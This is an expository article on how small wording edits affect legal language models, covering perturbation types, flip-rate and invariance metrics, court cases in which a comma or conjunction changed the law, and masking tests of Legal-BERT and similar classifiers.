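# How small changes of wording in legal text affect language models

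## Legal language models and how their robustness is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and applies them to new text. In law, language models sort contract clauses by topic, predict how a court will decide a case and answer questions about statutes and insurance policies. Researchers call a legal model robust when its answers stay the same after rewordings that make no legal difference. They test this by making a small, deliberate change to the text, called a perturbation, and comparing the model's answers before and after. A sound model should also change its answer accordingly when an edit alters the law or the facts.

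Lawyers, judges and the public already use language models. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists question answering, summarizing court opinions and drafting pleadings among current uses. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) begins with the US federal judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes judges, practitioners and scholars as experimenting with such queries, which suggests that the practice is not yet settled. People without a lawyer encounter language models through customer-service chatbots and plain-language versions of legal documents. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian ruling that held an airline liable after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy. It also warns that readers may turn out to be uninsured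 if the simplified version of their insurance clause omits a qualifier.

### Two kinds of model

Most of the research concerns either fine-tuned classifiers or large language models (LLMs). A fine-tuned classifier is a fairly small model that chooses among fixed labels. The best known is BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In pretraining, BERT learns to predict hidden words in ordinary text from the words around them. RoBERTa has the same basic design but is pretrained on ten times as much text, 160 gigabytes instead of 16.

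*LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Legal-BERT and compared three ways of applying BERT to law: using it unchanged, continuing its training on legal text, and training it on legal text from the start. The version in common use had "legal pretraining", meaning that it was trained from the start on 12 gigabytes of legislation, court cases and contracts, with a vocabulary built from those documents.

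*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), which presents a collection of seven English legal datasets, describes how these models label text. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates those numbers using the other tokens. The numbers for a special marker at the start of the text come to summarize the whole passage, and a final layer converts them into one score per label. If exactly one label can apply, the scores become probabilities that add up to one, and the model chooses the most probable label. If several can apply, each label gets a separate probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network using examples with known labels.

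BERT and similar models can process at most 512 tokens at once, and court cases are far longer. For these cases, LexGLUE encodes each paragraph separately, up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each, and combines the results with a small second network. An edit beyond these limits cannot change the answer because the model never receives the edited text.

Legal pretraining modestly improves performance on unedited text. Across the LexGLUE tasks, Legal-BERT averaged 79.8 and BERT 77.8 in micro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels the model finds. Singh, Karaca and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Customized vs. Generalist Transformer-based Models for Legal Contract Classification*, compared 13 legal models with 9 general ones on contract tasks and concluded that the legal models do better. Some margins were small, and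 RoBERTa-large, a larger general model, came first on one of the three tasks. Small classifiers also beat fine-tuned general models of 3 and 7 billion parameters at sorting contract provisions, but those general models are far smaller than today's leading LLMs. None of these scores measures whether a model's output stays the same when the text is reworded.

An LLM receives its task as a written prompt and generates an answer one token at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It has no fixed list of labels, so researchers have to turn a classification task into a written question. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) did this for LexGLUE with a template for each dataset that presents the document, then the question, then the permitted labels.

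Researchers also have to turn the model's reply into a label. One way is to read the generated text. Purushothama and colleagues instead added up the probabilities that the first token of the reply would be "yes", "Yes" or "YES", did the same for "no", and took the larger sum as the answer. This avoids having to interpret a rambling reply, but it is further from how a judge or a customer would use a chatbot.

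A classifier takes only the legal text as input, so that is all a tester can perturb. An LLM processes the legal text, the question and the answer options as one sequence of tokens, so a change to any of them can alter the result. Many LLM services also give different replies to the same prompt, so a test has to separate this variation from the effect of the edit.

### The tasks

Robustness studies mostly use datasets that other researchers built to measure accuracy. For example, *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two datasets described here to test masking attacks on classifiers.

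The ECtHR dataset holds about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Given the facts of a case, the model must identify which of ten articles the court found violated, if any. In a variant of the task, it must identify which articles the applicant alleged were violated. In one case, the French interior ministry banned an association's book on the Basque conflict, and border police turned back more than two thousand copies. The correct labels for this case are the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression.

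In LEDGAR, the model reads one provision from a contract filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and assigns it one of 100 topics. For example, a provision that keeps the rest of the agreement in force if a court strikes down one term belongs under "severability". The LexGLUE version has 80,000 provisions.

**Criminal charges (CAIL2018 and LEVEN).** *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 2.68 million Chinese criminal cases with a single defendant, each paired with the law articles, charge and prison term in the judgment. In its sample entry, the court convicted a defendant named Hu of intentional injury under article 234 of the criminal law and imposed a twelve-month sentence. The ten most common of the 202 charges account for 79% of cases, so a model can look accurate while failing on rare charges. One early network chose the correct charge in 97.6%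 of cases, but its average recall across charges, with each charge weighted equally, was only 21.4%.

*LEVEN* (2022) is a dataset built for detecting events in Chinese legal documents, not for choosing charges. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used case facts from *LEVEN* and a second dataset in *J&H*, a study of LLM robustness. They wrote multiple-choice questions with one correct charge and three that legal professionals easily confuse with it. In their example, a factory worker's unsafe conduct sets a conveyor belt on fire, and the correct charge of negligently causing a serious accident is easily confused with arson.

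Purushothama and colleagues used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident breaks the satellite navigation unit inside. The question is whether the policy covers the unit. A similar task in *LegalBench* (2023), a large set of legal reasoning tests, allows a third answer, that coverage is unclear.

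"Correct" means different things across the four. The human rights and criminal labels come from court decisions, and LexGLUE's were extracted automatically and not rechecked by lawyers. The insurance answers come from members of the public, because Purushothama and colleagues were studying how ordinary readers understand the words. The data they used has answers from about 30 people per scenario. A model that disagrees with the majority of those people has misjudged lay opinion, which a court might not share.

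### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

A *semantic* perturbation of the lease clause "Tenant may terminate this lease on 30 days' notice" changes its words, for example by substituting a synonym or adding a phrase. A *syntactic* perturbation changes the clause's sentence structure but keeps its content words.

| Edited clause | Kind of edit | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|
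| "This lease may be terminated by Tenant on 30 days' notice" | Syntactic: active to passive | None |
| "On 30 days' notice, Tenant may terminate this lease" | Syntactic: new order | None |
| "Tenant may end this lease on 30 days' notice" | Semantic: synonym | Normally none, unless the contract or the law gives "terminate" a special sense |
| "Tenant shall terminate this lease on 30 days' notice" | Semantic: "shall" for "may" | A right becomes a duty |

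An edit is *label-preserving* if the legally correct answer stays the same and *label-changing* if it does not. Which it is depends on the task as well as the clause. One dataset in Singh and colleagues' comparison labels lease clauses by type, such as obligation, entitlement or prohibition. Replacing "may" with "shall" in a termination clause changes the correct label there from entitlement to obligation. The same edit is label-preserving for a classifier that sorts provisions by topic, because both versions are about termination. Testers therefore have to recheck the labels when they reuse edits on a new task.

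The size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. Baral altered the legal force of Quebec statutes, written in French, with 373 small changes, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). On average, the edited sentence shared 93% of its tokens with the original. Changes in sentence structure are also a poor guide to changes in meaning. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* (2018), a study of general English, turned "A woman is using a large umbrella" into the passive, which keeps the meaning, and then swapped the two nouns to get a woman "being used by a large umbrella". In a contract, "Landlord shall be notified by Tenant" and "Tenant shall be notified by Landlord" contain the same words but put the duty on different parties.

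Chen, Cai and colleagues state the two requirements formally for legal cases. Let *x* be the original text, τ(*x*) the edited text and *f* the model. The model should satisfy *f*(τ(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) after a label-preserving edit, and *f*(τ(*x*)) = *y*<sub>τ</sub> after a label-changing edit, where *y*<sub>τ</sub> is the new correct answer. In their account, paraphrasing the text or changing irrelevant background or the defendant's ethnicity should not affect a criminal verdict. Changes to the defendant's intent, the sum of money involved or a claim of self-defence may properly affect it.

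Label-preserving edits can affect a model because it works on tokens and does not use a human reader's sense that two sentences are equivalent. Tran (2026) catalogues 68 perturbations in *perturber*, a software library for tests of this kind. Many are simpler than replacing a word with a synonym, such as typing errors, changes in capitalization and stray quotation marks. In one of Tran's examples from general question answering, a doubled space turned a right answer wrong. The extra space lengthened the token sequence, but a swap of easily confused words also produced a wrong answer without changing the number of tokens, so length alone does not explain the effect.

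### Measuring the effect

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 100 cases and gets 80 right. After every case is edited in a way that doesn't change the correct answer, the model gets 11 of those 80 wrong and 3 of the other 20 right.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the edit | Right answers on original texts ÷ all cases | 80/100 = 80% |
| Accuracy under perturbation | Right answers on edited texts ÷ all cases | (80 − 11 + 3)/100 = 72% |
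| Flip rate | Answers that differ before and after ÷ all cases | (11 + 3)/100 = 14% |
| Invariance rate | 1 − flip rate | 86% |
| Performance drop ratio | 1 − (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before) | 1 − 72/80 = 10% |

Hu and colleagues report the performance drop ratio, which expresses the accuracy lost after an edit as a share of the original accuracy. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 50% to 42% has a ratio of 16%. The ratio is negative when accuracy rises.

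Accuracy and the performance drop ratio reflect only the net effect of gains and losses. If seven answers had turned wrong and seven had turned right, accuracy would have stayed at 80% and the ratio at zero, but the flip rate would still have been 14%. The same drop in accuracy can also come from very different numbers of flips. With 80 right answers out of 100 at the start and 72 at the end, the flip rate can be as low as 8%, if no wrong answer turns right, or as high as 48%, if all 20 wrong answers turn right and 28 right ones turn wrong. Errors that cancel out in the total still matter to the people affected, such as the 14 whose cases changed in the example.

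A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change. Tran found that swapping easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested, though around fifty answers changed on each. In a legal test, Hu and colleagues replaced a random everyday word in the case facts with a synonym, and GPT-3.5's accuracy was 67.1% before and after, a performance drop ratio of zero. The model may have given the same answers both times, or many answers may have changed from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right.

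When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate but does not change accuracy. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same perturbation, but one lost six percentage points of accuracy and the other lost eight. The first model had switched between wrong answers more often.

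Some studies therefore report the direction of the flips. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) gives separate flip rates for answers that start right and answers that start wrong. In the worked example, these are 11/80, or about 14%, and 3/20, or 15%. Studies of deliberate attacks often call the first rate the attack success rate. The paper also reports a stricter accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase of it correctly. If the original and the edited text were the only two wordings, the model in the example would score 69%.

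High invariance does not prove that a model is competent. Three of the 15 models that Purushothama and colleagues tested gave the same answer to all 138 insurance scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question. As long as it kept giving that answer, such a model would score perfectly on invariance to rewordings of the policies, but it would also miss every edit that changed who was covered. Invariance therefore has to be interpreted alongside accuracy and the model's response to edits that change the correct answer.

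Flip rates also depend on how the tester picked the edits. An average-case test applies edits chosen without looking at the model's response, such as one random synonym per document. A worst-case test tries many candidates and keeps the one most likely to change the answer. A 14% flip rate from a single random synonym would indicate a far more fragile model than the same rate from a search through hundreds of candidates.

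## When a small change of wording changes the law

In a paraphrase test for general English, the tester swaps in a synonym or reorders a sentence, checks that an ordinary reader would understand both versions alike, and expects the model to give the same answer to both. That check is too weak for legal text, because a statute may define only one of two everyday synonyms and a court may decide a case on a missing comma. Testers who wrongly assume that such an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged will mark down a model that correctly changes its answer and give credit to one that misses the change.

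### Words

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that US states have adopted with local changes, distinguishes terminating a contract from canceling it, though most people treat the two as the same. In New York's version (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-106*), a party terminates a contract when it uses a power given by the agreement or the law to end it for a reason other than breach, and cancels when it ends the contract because the other side breached it. Both acts release the parties from obligations that neither has yet performed and preserve claims for past breaches. But a party that cancels also keeps its remedies for breach of the whole contract or of the part still unperformed.

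Suppose a bakery orders twelve monthly deliveries of flour at a fixed price. The fourth never arrives, and flour has since become more expensive. If the bakery terminates under a clause that lets either side leave on notice, it can still claim for the missing delivery. If the breach is serious enough to justify canceling, and the bakery cancels, it can also claim the extra cost of buying the remaining eight deliveries elsewhere. Replacing "canceled" with "terminated" in a description of these events could therefore change how much money the bakery is owed.

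The official text in the New York State Senate's *Section 2-106* limits "contract" and "agreement" to sales of goods, unless the context requires otherwise. The section's definitions would not apply if "cancel" replaced "terminate" in the lease clause "Tenant may terminate this lease on 30 days' notice", because a lease of an apartment is not a sale of goods. The effect of the change would depend on the rest of the lease and on landlord and tenant law.

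Some defined terms look like ordinary words. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maine, interpreted the state's overtime law, which protects any "employee". The state's wage statute defines an employee as anyone whom an employer employs or permits to work, and then excludes several categories of people. "Worker" is a natural synonym, but substituting it would leave readers unsure whether those exclusions still applied. In contracts, drafters often mark defined terms with capital letters. If a lease defines "Premises" to include a parking space, "premises" in lower case may or may not include it. A change of capitalization, which doesn't affect the meaning of most general text, can therefore raise a legal question in a contract.

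Replacing "may" with "shall" turns the tenant's right to end the lease into a duty, but in a prohibition, "may not" and "shall not" mean nearly the same thing. Under the Maine law, an employer "may not require" more than 40 hours of work a week without paying time and a half for the extra hours, and "shall not require" would forbid the same thing. A tester therefore needs to read the rest of the sentence to tell whether this swap is safe.

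Even a word with no definition can cause trouble if the drafter uses it in one place and a synonym in another. Courts generally presume that a drafter who changes the word means something different, a principle often called the presumption of meaningful variation. In *O'Connor*, the dispute was over a Maine overtime law that exempted work including "packing for shipment or distribution" of certain foods. The dairy argued that "shipment" and "distribution" were synonyms, so "packing for distribution" would add nothing to "packing for shipment", and distribution had to be an exempt activity in its own right. The court thought it odd that a legislature would use "shipment" to describe what the packing was for and then "distribution" to name a separate activity, if it meant the same thing by both. It also pointed to another Maine statute that lists the two as separate activities. The drivers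 had plausibly argued that a seller ships goods through an outside carrier but distributes them with its own staff.

The same argument could arise from a synonym swap in the lease. Suppose another clause says that "on termination by Tenant, Landlord shall return the deposit within 14 days". If a tester changes "terminate" to "end" in the notice clause alone, the landlord can argue that a tenant who "ends" the lease has not "terminated" it and must wait longer for the deposit. The argument might well fail, since drafters also vary their words by accident, but it was not available before the edit. Replacing the word throughout the lease would avoid this contrast, which tests that substitute one random word per document can create. The risk is greatest when the edited text is a contract or statute. In a narrative of case facts, like those in which Hu and colleagues replaced everyday words, readers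 have less reason to assume that each change of word is deliberate.

### Commas, conjunctions and modifiers

The drivers in *O'Connor* delivered perishable food but did not pack it. The overtime exemption covered the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" farm produce, meat and fish products, and perishable foods. The dairy read the end of the list as two exempt activities, "packing for shipment" and "distribution", which would have denied the drivers overtime pay. The drivers read it as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. A comma after "shipment" would have decided the dispute in the dairy's favor.

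Each side had good grammatical arguments. The dairy pointed out that a list normally has a conjunction before its last item, and the only one here was the "or" before "distribution". It could also explain the missing comma, because Maine's drafting manual tells drafters to omit the comma before the last item in a series. The drivers replied that every undisputed activity in the list ends in "-ing", while "shipment" and "distribution" do not, which suggests that those two words play the same grammatical role. They added that the manual warns drafters to take care when an item in a series has a modifier, as "packing" does here.

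The First Circuit found the exemption ambiguous even after considering its purpose and history. Maine law requires courts to interpret ambiguous wage laws liberally to serve their remedial purpose, so the drivers won. Other judges had found the text clearer. A federal magistrate judge and a district judge had sided with the dairy, and a Maine trial court had earlier held that the exemption clearly covered distribution.

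Many lists are clear without a final comma. The dairy cited many other Maine lists that lacked one, and the court observed that the omission created no ambiguity about the last item in any of them. A tester could add a comma to "hours, earnings and deductions" without changing its meaning. How strongly a missing comma supports one reading also depends on local drafting habits. The court cited an analysis that found that only seven states, including Maine, either do not require the final comma or forbid it. In a state whose drafters routinely include the comma, its absence would have been stronger evidence for the drivers.

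In another case, the disputed word was "and". The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), considered a "safety valve" that lets judges sentence some drug offenders below the mandatory minimum. One requirement concerns the defendant's record, which federal guidelines convert into points: two for an earlier sentence of between 60 days and 13 months, and three for anything longer. In simplified form, the defendant must not have

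- A: more than four criminal history points,
- B: a prior three-point offense, *and*
- C: a prior two-point violent offense.

Mark Pulsifer had two prior three-point offenses. He therefore had A and B but not C, and faced at least 15 years in prison unless he qualified for the safety valve. He argued that only the combination of all three disqualified a defendant. The government argued that any one of them did. In logical notation, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", the two readings are:

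- Pulsifer: ¬(A ∧ B ∧ C)
- The government: ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C

The Court accepted that grammar allows both readings, and ruled for the government by six votes to three because of the list's content. Anyone with a three-point offense and a two-point violent offense already has five points, so requirement A would never make a difference on Pulsifer's reading. His reading would also have allowed leniency for a defendant with several three-point violent offenses but no two-point one.

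A tester who wanted to simplify this provision might write "does not have A, does not have B, and does not have C". This edit only repeats words already in the text, but before the ruling its legal effect depended on the court. Four federal appeals courts had adopted the government's reading, under which the edit would have changed nothing. Three had adopted Pulsifer's, under which it would have made some defendants ineligible. Since March 2024, the edit has left the law unchanged in every federal court. A label that was right when a researcher built a dataset can therefore go out of date even if the text stays the same.

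Modifiers raise a similar problem when they follow a list, because the reader must decide whether they apply to every item or only the last. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a ten-year mandatory minimum for people convicted of possessing child pornography who had a prior state conviction related to "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Avondale Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexually abusing his adult girlfriend (SCOTUSblog, *Lockhart v. United States*, 2016). The Court held, by six votes to two, that "involving a minor or ward" limited only "abusive sexual conduct", so the minimum applied to him. It relied on the rule of the last antecedent, under which a limiting phrase ordinarily modifies only the noun or phrase just before it (quoted in Hawkins, *Lockhart v. United States*, 2016). Justice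 Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought an ordinary reader would apply the limit to all three crimes.

Five years later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court took the wider approach to a different list. The statute in that case defines an automatic dialing system as equipment able to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". If that phrase limited only "produce", equipment that only stored numbers could qualify. The Court applied the phrase to both verbs, citing the series-qualifier canon, under which a modifier at the end of a series normally applies to the whole series. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, the statute did not cover Facebook's notification system because the system did not use such a generator to store or produce numbers.

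Both principles describe what is normal, and either can give way to context. A tester therefore can't work out a modifier's reach from its position alone. Nor is it safe to reorder a list, although in general English that seems one of the mildest edits available. Consider two ways of moving "abusive sexual conduct" to the front of the list in *Lockhart*:

| Reordered list | What the limit covers if it attaches to the nearest item |
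|---|---|
| "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward, aggravated sexual abuse, or sexual abuse" | Abusive sexual conduct, as the Court held for the original |
| "abusive sexual conduct, aggravated sexual abuse, or sexual abuse involving a minor or ward" | Sexual abuse, which the Court had left unrestricted |

The upper version keeps the law as the majority understood it, but on Kagan's reading it changes the law, because two crimes lose a limit that she thought applied to them. The lower version leaves the limit at the end of the list, as an automatic reordering tool might, so the limit applies to a different crime under the rule of the last antecedent.

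### The case for safe rewrites

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often rewording matters. They reach appeals courts because the wording is hard to interpret, and nobody litigates the many sentences that everyone understands the same way. Research on people who read contracts also suggests that careful rewriting can preserve legal content.

Much of this research comes from Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson, who study how people process legal language. Their *What did I sign?* (2021) found that people recalled and understood less of a contract in legal style than of the same content in plain English. For *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), they compared contracts with nine other kinds of written and spoken English, using about 10 million words of text in total. Contracts had unusually high proportions of rare words,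 passives, non-standard capitals and center-embedded clauses. A center-embedded clause sits in the middle of another sentence, so the reader has to remember how the outer sentence began. In two experiments with 184 participants in total, people recalled and understood excerpts with these features less well than excerpts without them. Even experienced readers had this difficulty, and embedded clauses harmed recall more than the other features did.

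The researchers then ran two experiments with lawyers, published in 2023 and described by MIT News in *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. Cosmos reports that 105 lawyers took part in the first and 102 in the second. According to Big Think, the first experiment used twelve pairs of contract excerpts, each with one version in legalese and one in plain English. The lawyers in that experiment recalled about 45% of the legalese and more than 50% of the plain text. Non-lawyers in the earlier research recalled about 38% of the legalese and between 45% and 50% of the plain text.

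In the second experiment, a new group of lawyers rated the excerpts. They judged the plain versions to be as enforceable as the legalese, better in overall quality, and more likely to win a client's agreement. They were also more willing to sign the plain versions and to hire their writers.

These ratings are encouraging but do not establish that the paired excerpts had the same legal effect. A contract is enforceable if a court will give effect to it, so a lease with 30 days' notice and one with 60 days' notice may be equally enforceable yet give the tenant different rights. The lawyers also had little chance to spot such differences. Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contract drafters, reviewed the research in Adams on Contract Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* and noted that some participants received the legalese and others the plain text, so none saw the two versions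 side by side.

Adams also thinks the question about enforceability was misconceived. The researchers wrote each pair to express the same meaning, so if they succeeded, both versions had to be equally enforceable. In the one pair that Adams examined, the legalese contained rare terms such as "inter se" and "scienter", which appeared in only 21 and 13 contracts respectively in 60 days of US securities filings. It contained none of the common phrases that lead to disputes, such as "time of the essence" or "indemnify and hold harmless". Adams acknowledges that if it had, one could argue that the two versions differed in meaning. The experiments therefore support simplifying sentence structure more than they support replacing terms whose legal effect lawyers dispute.

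James and Moriarty (2021), in *Evaluating Two Leases*, offer weaker evidence from real documents. A small business in Australia was negotiating for two similar offices, one with a lease in traditional legalese and the other with a plain-language lease drafted by a state law society. Lawyers rated the plain lease 76 out of 100 for legal effectiveness and the traditional one 59. But these were different agreements with different landlords, so the scores reflect how well each was drafted and can't show that one accurately translated the other. One in five of the lawyers still preferred the traditional lease overall, saying that courts and lawyers were more used to such language.

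The rewrites that Martínez and colleagues recommend can still go wrong in the details. Take this clause with an embedded condition:

> "Tenant, if Landlord, having received written notice, does not object within ten days, may sublet the apartment."

A tester might split it into two sentences: "Tenant may sublet the apartment after giving Landlord written notice. Landlord has ten days from receiving the notice to object." This is easier to read, but it states when the ten days begin, which the original left the reader to infer, and it no longer makes clear that an objection prevents the sublet. A better version is "Tenant may sublet the apartment if Landlord has received written notice and does not object within ten days." This removes the embedding but keeps the condition and the uncertainty about when the ten days begin.

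Switching between active and passive needs similar care. The passive version of the lease clause keeps the original meaning only if it includes "by Tenant". If the tester drops those words, as English speakers often do in the passive, the landlord can argue that the clause applies to both sides. To turn a passive that names no actor into an active sentence, the tester must choose who acts.

### A test of legal equivalence

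Two wordings are legally equivalent if they give the same rights, duties and outcomes under the applicable law. That standard is very hard to meet for every question anyone might ask about a document. A robustness test needs a narrower standard because the model is given a particular question. The edit must leave the correct answer to that question unchanged, in a given jurisdiction and on a given date, with the rest of the document held fixed.

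This can be written as a formula. Let *L*(*t*; *q*, *j*, *d*) be the set of answers to question *q* that a competent lawyer could reasonably defend when the clause has wording *t*, where *j* is the law of the jurisdiction at the relevant date and *d* is the rest of the document. Changing *t* to *t*′ preserves legal equivalence for that question if

*L*(*t*′; *q*, *j*, *d*) = *L*(*t*; *q*, *j*, *d*).

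The formula uses a set of answers because the law is sometimes unsettled. Before the appeal in *O'Connor*, a lawyer could reasonably have answered either that the exemption covered the drivers or that it did not. With a comma after "shipment", only the first answer would have been defensible. The comma would have changed the set even for someone who already agreed with the dairy. A dataset with only "yes" and "no" labels can't record that kind of change, but the insurance task in *LegalBench* can because it also allows "unclear".

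To apply the test, someone has to put the edited clause back into the full document and look for other uses of the replaced word, definitions, and clauses that the edit contradicts. They then ask whether a lawyer for the other side could use the new wording to argue for a different answer. Software can find the repeated words, but lawyers need to judge whether the new wording supports such an argument.

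In the lease example, much depends on the question. The original clause in the table is "Tenant may terminate this lease on 30 days' notice", and the lease also contains the clause on returning the deposit after "termination by Tenant".

| Edited clause | How much notice must Tenant give? | Can Landlord use this clause to end the lease? | If Tenant leaves under it, is the deposit due within 14 days? |
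|---|---|---|---|
| "Tenant may end this lease on 30 days' notice" | Same answer | Same answer | Open to argument, because the deposit clause still refers to "termination" |
| "This lease may be terminated on 30 days' notice" | Same answer | Open to argument; previously no | Same answer |
| "Tenant may terminate this lease on one month's notice" | Different answer: 28 to 31 days, depending on the month | Same answer | Same answer |

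Each edit matters for one of the questions and is neutral for the other two. The answers could also change with the jurisdiction. If local law let every tenant leave on 14 days' notice whatever the lease said, replacing "30 days'" with "one month's" would not change how soon the tenant could leave. But "one month" would still be the wrong answer to a question about what the lease itself requires.

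## Masking words and punctuation in legal classifiers

A legal classifier can score well on unedited text while relying on words that have no bearing on the law. *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) tested for this by hiding or deleting small items, such as a comma or a word like "the", and counting how often the prediction changed. It is the main average-case test of fine-tuned legal classifiers, with edits chosen by fixed rules. In its most striking example, hiding one square bracket in the facts of a human rights case changed Legal-BERT's prediction from no violation to violations of several articles, including the rights to liberty and freedom of expression.

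### Why an ordinary test set misses irrelevant cues

Chen and colleagues divide a case into three variables. *C* is the information that legally determines the outcome, *N* is everything else in the text, and *Y* is the judgment. In their example, Bob, a 47-year-old white European man, robs Alice of her car. The robbery belongs to *C*. Bob's age, race and sex belong to *N*, as does the writer's use of words such as "a" and "of". A court should convict Bob of robbery whatever *N* contains, so *Y* should depend only on *C*.

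A classifier receives the whole text, *T*, rather than *C* and *N* separately, and learns *P*(*Y* | *T*), the probability of each judgment given that text. Training reinforces any pattern that reduces error. Suppose the men in a set of robbery cases happened to cause more damage than the women and therefore received longer sentences. A model could then lower its training error by predicting longer sentences for men, even when the damage was the same. The researchers sketch 25 sets of relationships that a model might learn among the three variables. They count 11 that could fit the training data perfectly, only one of which is legally sound.

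Accuracy on a test set can't separate these 11 if the test cases resemble the training cases. Male robbers will have caused more damage in both sets, so a model that relies on sex will get right answers in both. The mistake shows only where the pattern doesn't hold, for example in another country's cases or after an edit that changes *N* but not *C*. The ECtHR sets differ somewhat, since the training cases date from 2001 to 2016 and the test cases from 2017 to 2019. But both come from the same court, and a cue that depends on its drafting habits can easily still work in the later cases.

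T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that paragraph numbers were such a cue in an older ECtHR dataset that labels cases as "violation" or "no violation". The dataset's compilers had put complaints that the court rejected on procedural grounds under "no violation". The facts of those complaints begin at lower paragraph numbers because, in other cases, a separate section on procedure comes first. A classifier built on Legal-BERT scored 81.2 in macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. Removing the paragraph numbers from the test cases lowered its score to 51.2. A classifier trained without the numbers scored 82.7, so they were not needed to perform well.

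The word "represented" had a similar effect. Inserting it into the facts of a violation case flipped the predictions of trained networks, and almost all the rejected complaints open with a stock sentence that mentions the applicant's lawyer. The labels were also poor. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation" were real findings of no violation.

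Some cues may come from the judgment. Court staff draft the facts during the proceedings but finalize them only after the court has decided. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) describes the facts in current datasets as after-the-fact justification that contains superficial signs of the outcome. If so, legally irrelevant wording can still predict the result, because whoever finalized the text knew the result. The paper suggests using the parties' legal briefs instead.

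### The eight edits

Chen and colleagues designed their edits on the advice of legal experts, who said that some would never change the judgment and the others usually would not. Most of the edits "mask" an item, which means replacing it with the placeholder that marks a hidden word during BERT's pretraining. The table shows the edits applied to an invented sentence, "12. In May, the police had searched her flat."

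| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| A function word | Mask "her" |
| Any single word | Mask "searched" |
| A punctuation mark | Mask the comma |
| An article before a noun | Mask "the" |
| An auxiliary verb | Mask "had" |
| A preposition, with exceptions | Mask "In" |
| The number in front of a passage | Delete "12" |
| The dot after that number | Delete the dot |

The exceptions are "of", "for" and any preposition between two numbers. "Of" can show who owns something, and "for" can show whether a person acted on purpose. The researchers give no reason for the third exception, but the "to" in "5 to 10 years" marks a range.

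Other words could have been left unmasked for the same reason. "Without" is a preposition too, and masking it in "without a warrant" leaves the reader unable to tell whether the police had one. Neither version lists the function words, so it is unclear whether they include "not". The categories also overlap, since articles, auxiliaries and prepositions are all function words. Masking a function word and masking a preposition gave nearly identical results for every model, so the eight edits amount to fewer than eight separate tests.

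The researchers measure stability with a "certified ratio", which is the same as the invariance rate and so counts a prediction as stable even if it is wrong both before and after the edit. The name is misleading because "certified" in robustness research usually refers to a mathematical proof that no edit of a given kind can change the answer. Here it only describes the results of the edits the researchers tried.

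### How often predictions changed

Legal-BERT kept at least 99.5% of its predictions under every edit on the two ECtHR tasks. It was less stable on LEDGAR, the contract dataset, where it kept 88.7% when the researchers masked any single word and between 94.5% and 98.4% under the other edits. The table gives some of the 2024 results. Longformer is a general model designed for long documents, and CASAM is the researchers' modification of Legal-BERT.

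| Model | ECtHR violations: any word | LEDGAR: any word | LEDGAR: punctuation | LEDGAR: auxiliary | LEDGAR: article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.3% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| RoBERTa | 99.2% | 79.1% | 96.0% | 70.0% | 98.4% |
| Longformer | 81.9% | 78.9% | 96.8% | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Legal-BERT | 99.6% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| CASAM | 99.8% | 89.7% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

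Length probably explains much of the gap between the datasets. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports that the median ECtHR training case has 984 words, so masking one word is a tiny change. A contract provision is usually far shorter. About 80% of the ECtHR training cases exceed BERT's 512-token limit, and neither version of the masking study explains how the researchers fitted long cases into the models. If they cut the cases short, an edit past the cut could not change the prediction and would count as a success for the model. Longformer's lower score on the ECtHR cases is consistent with this, since it can read more of each case, but it also differs from BERT in other ways.

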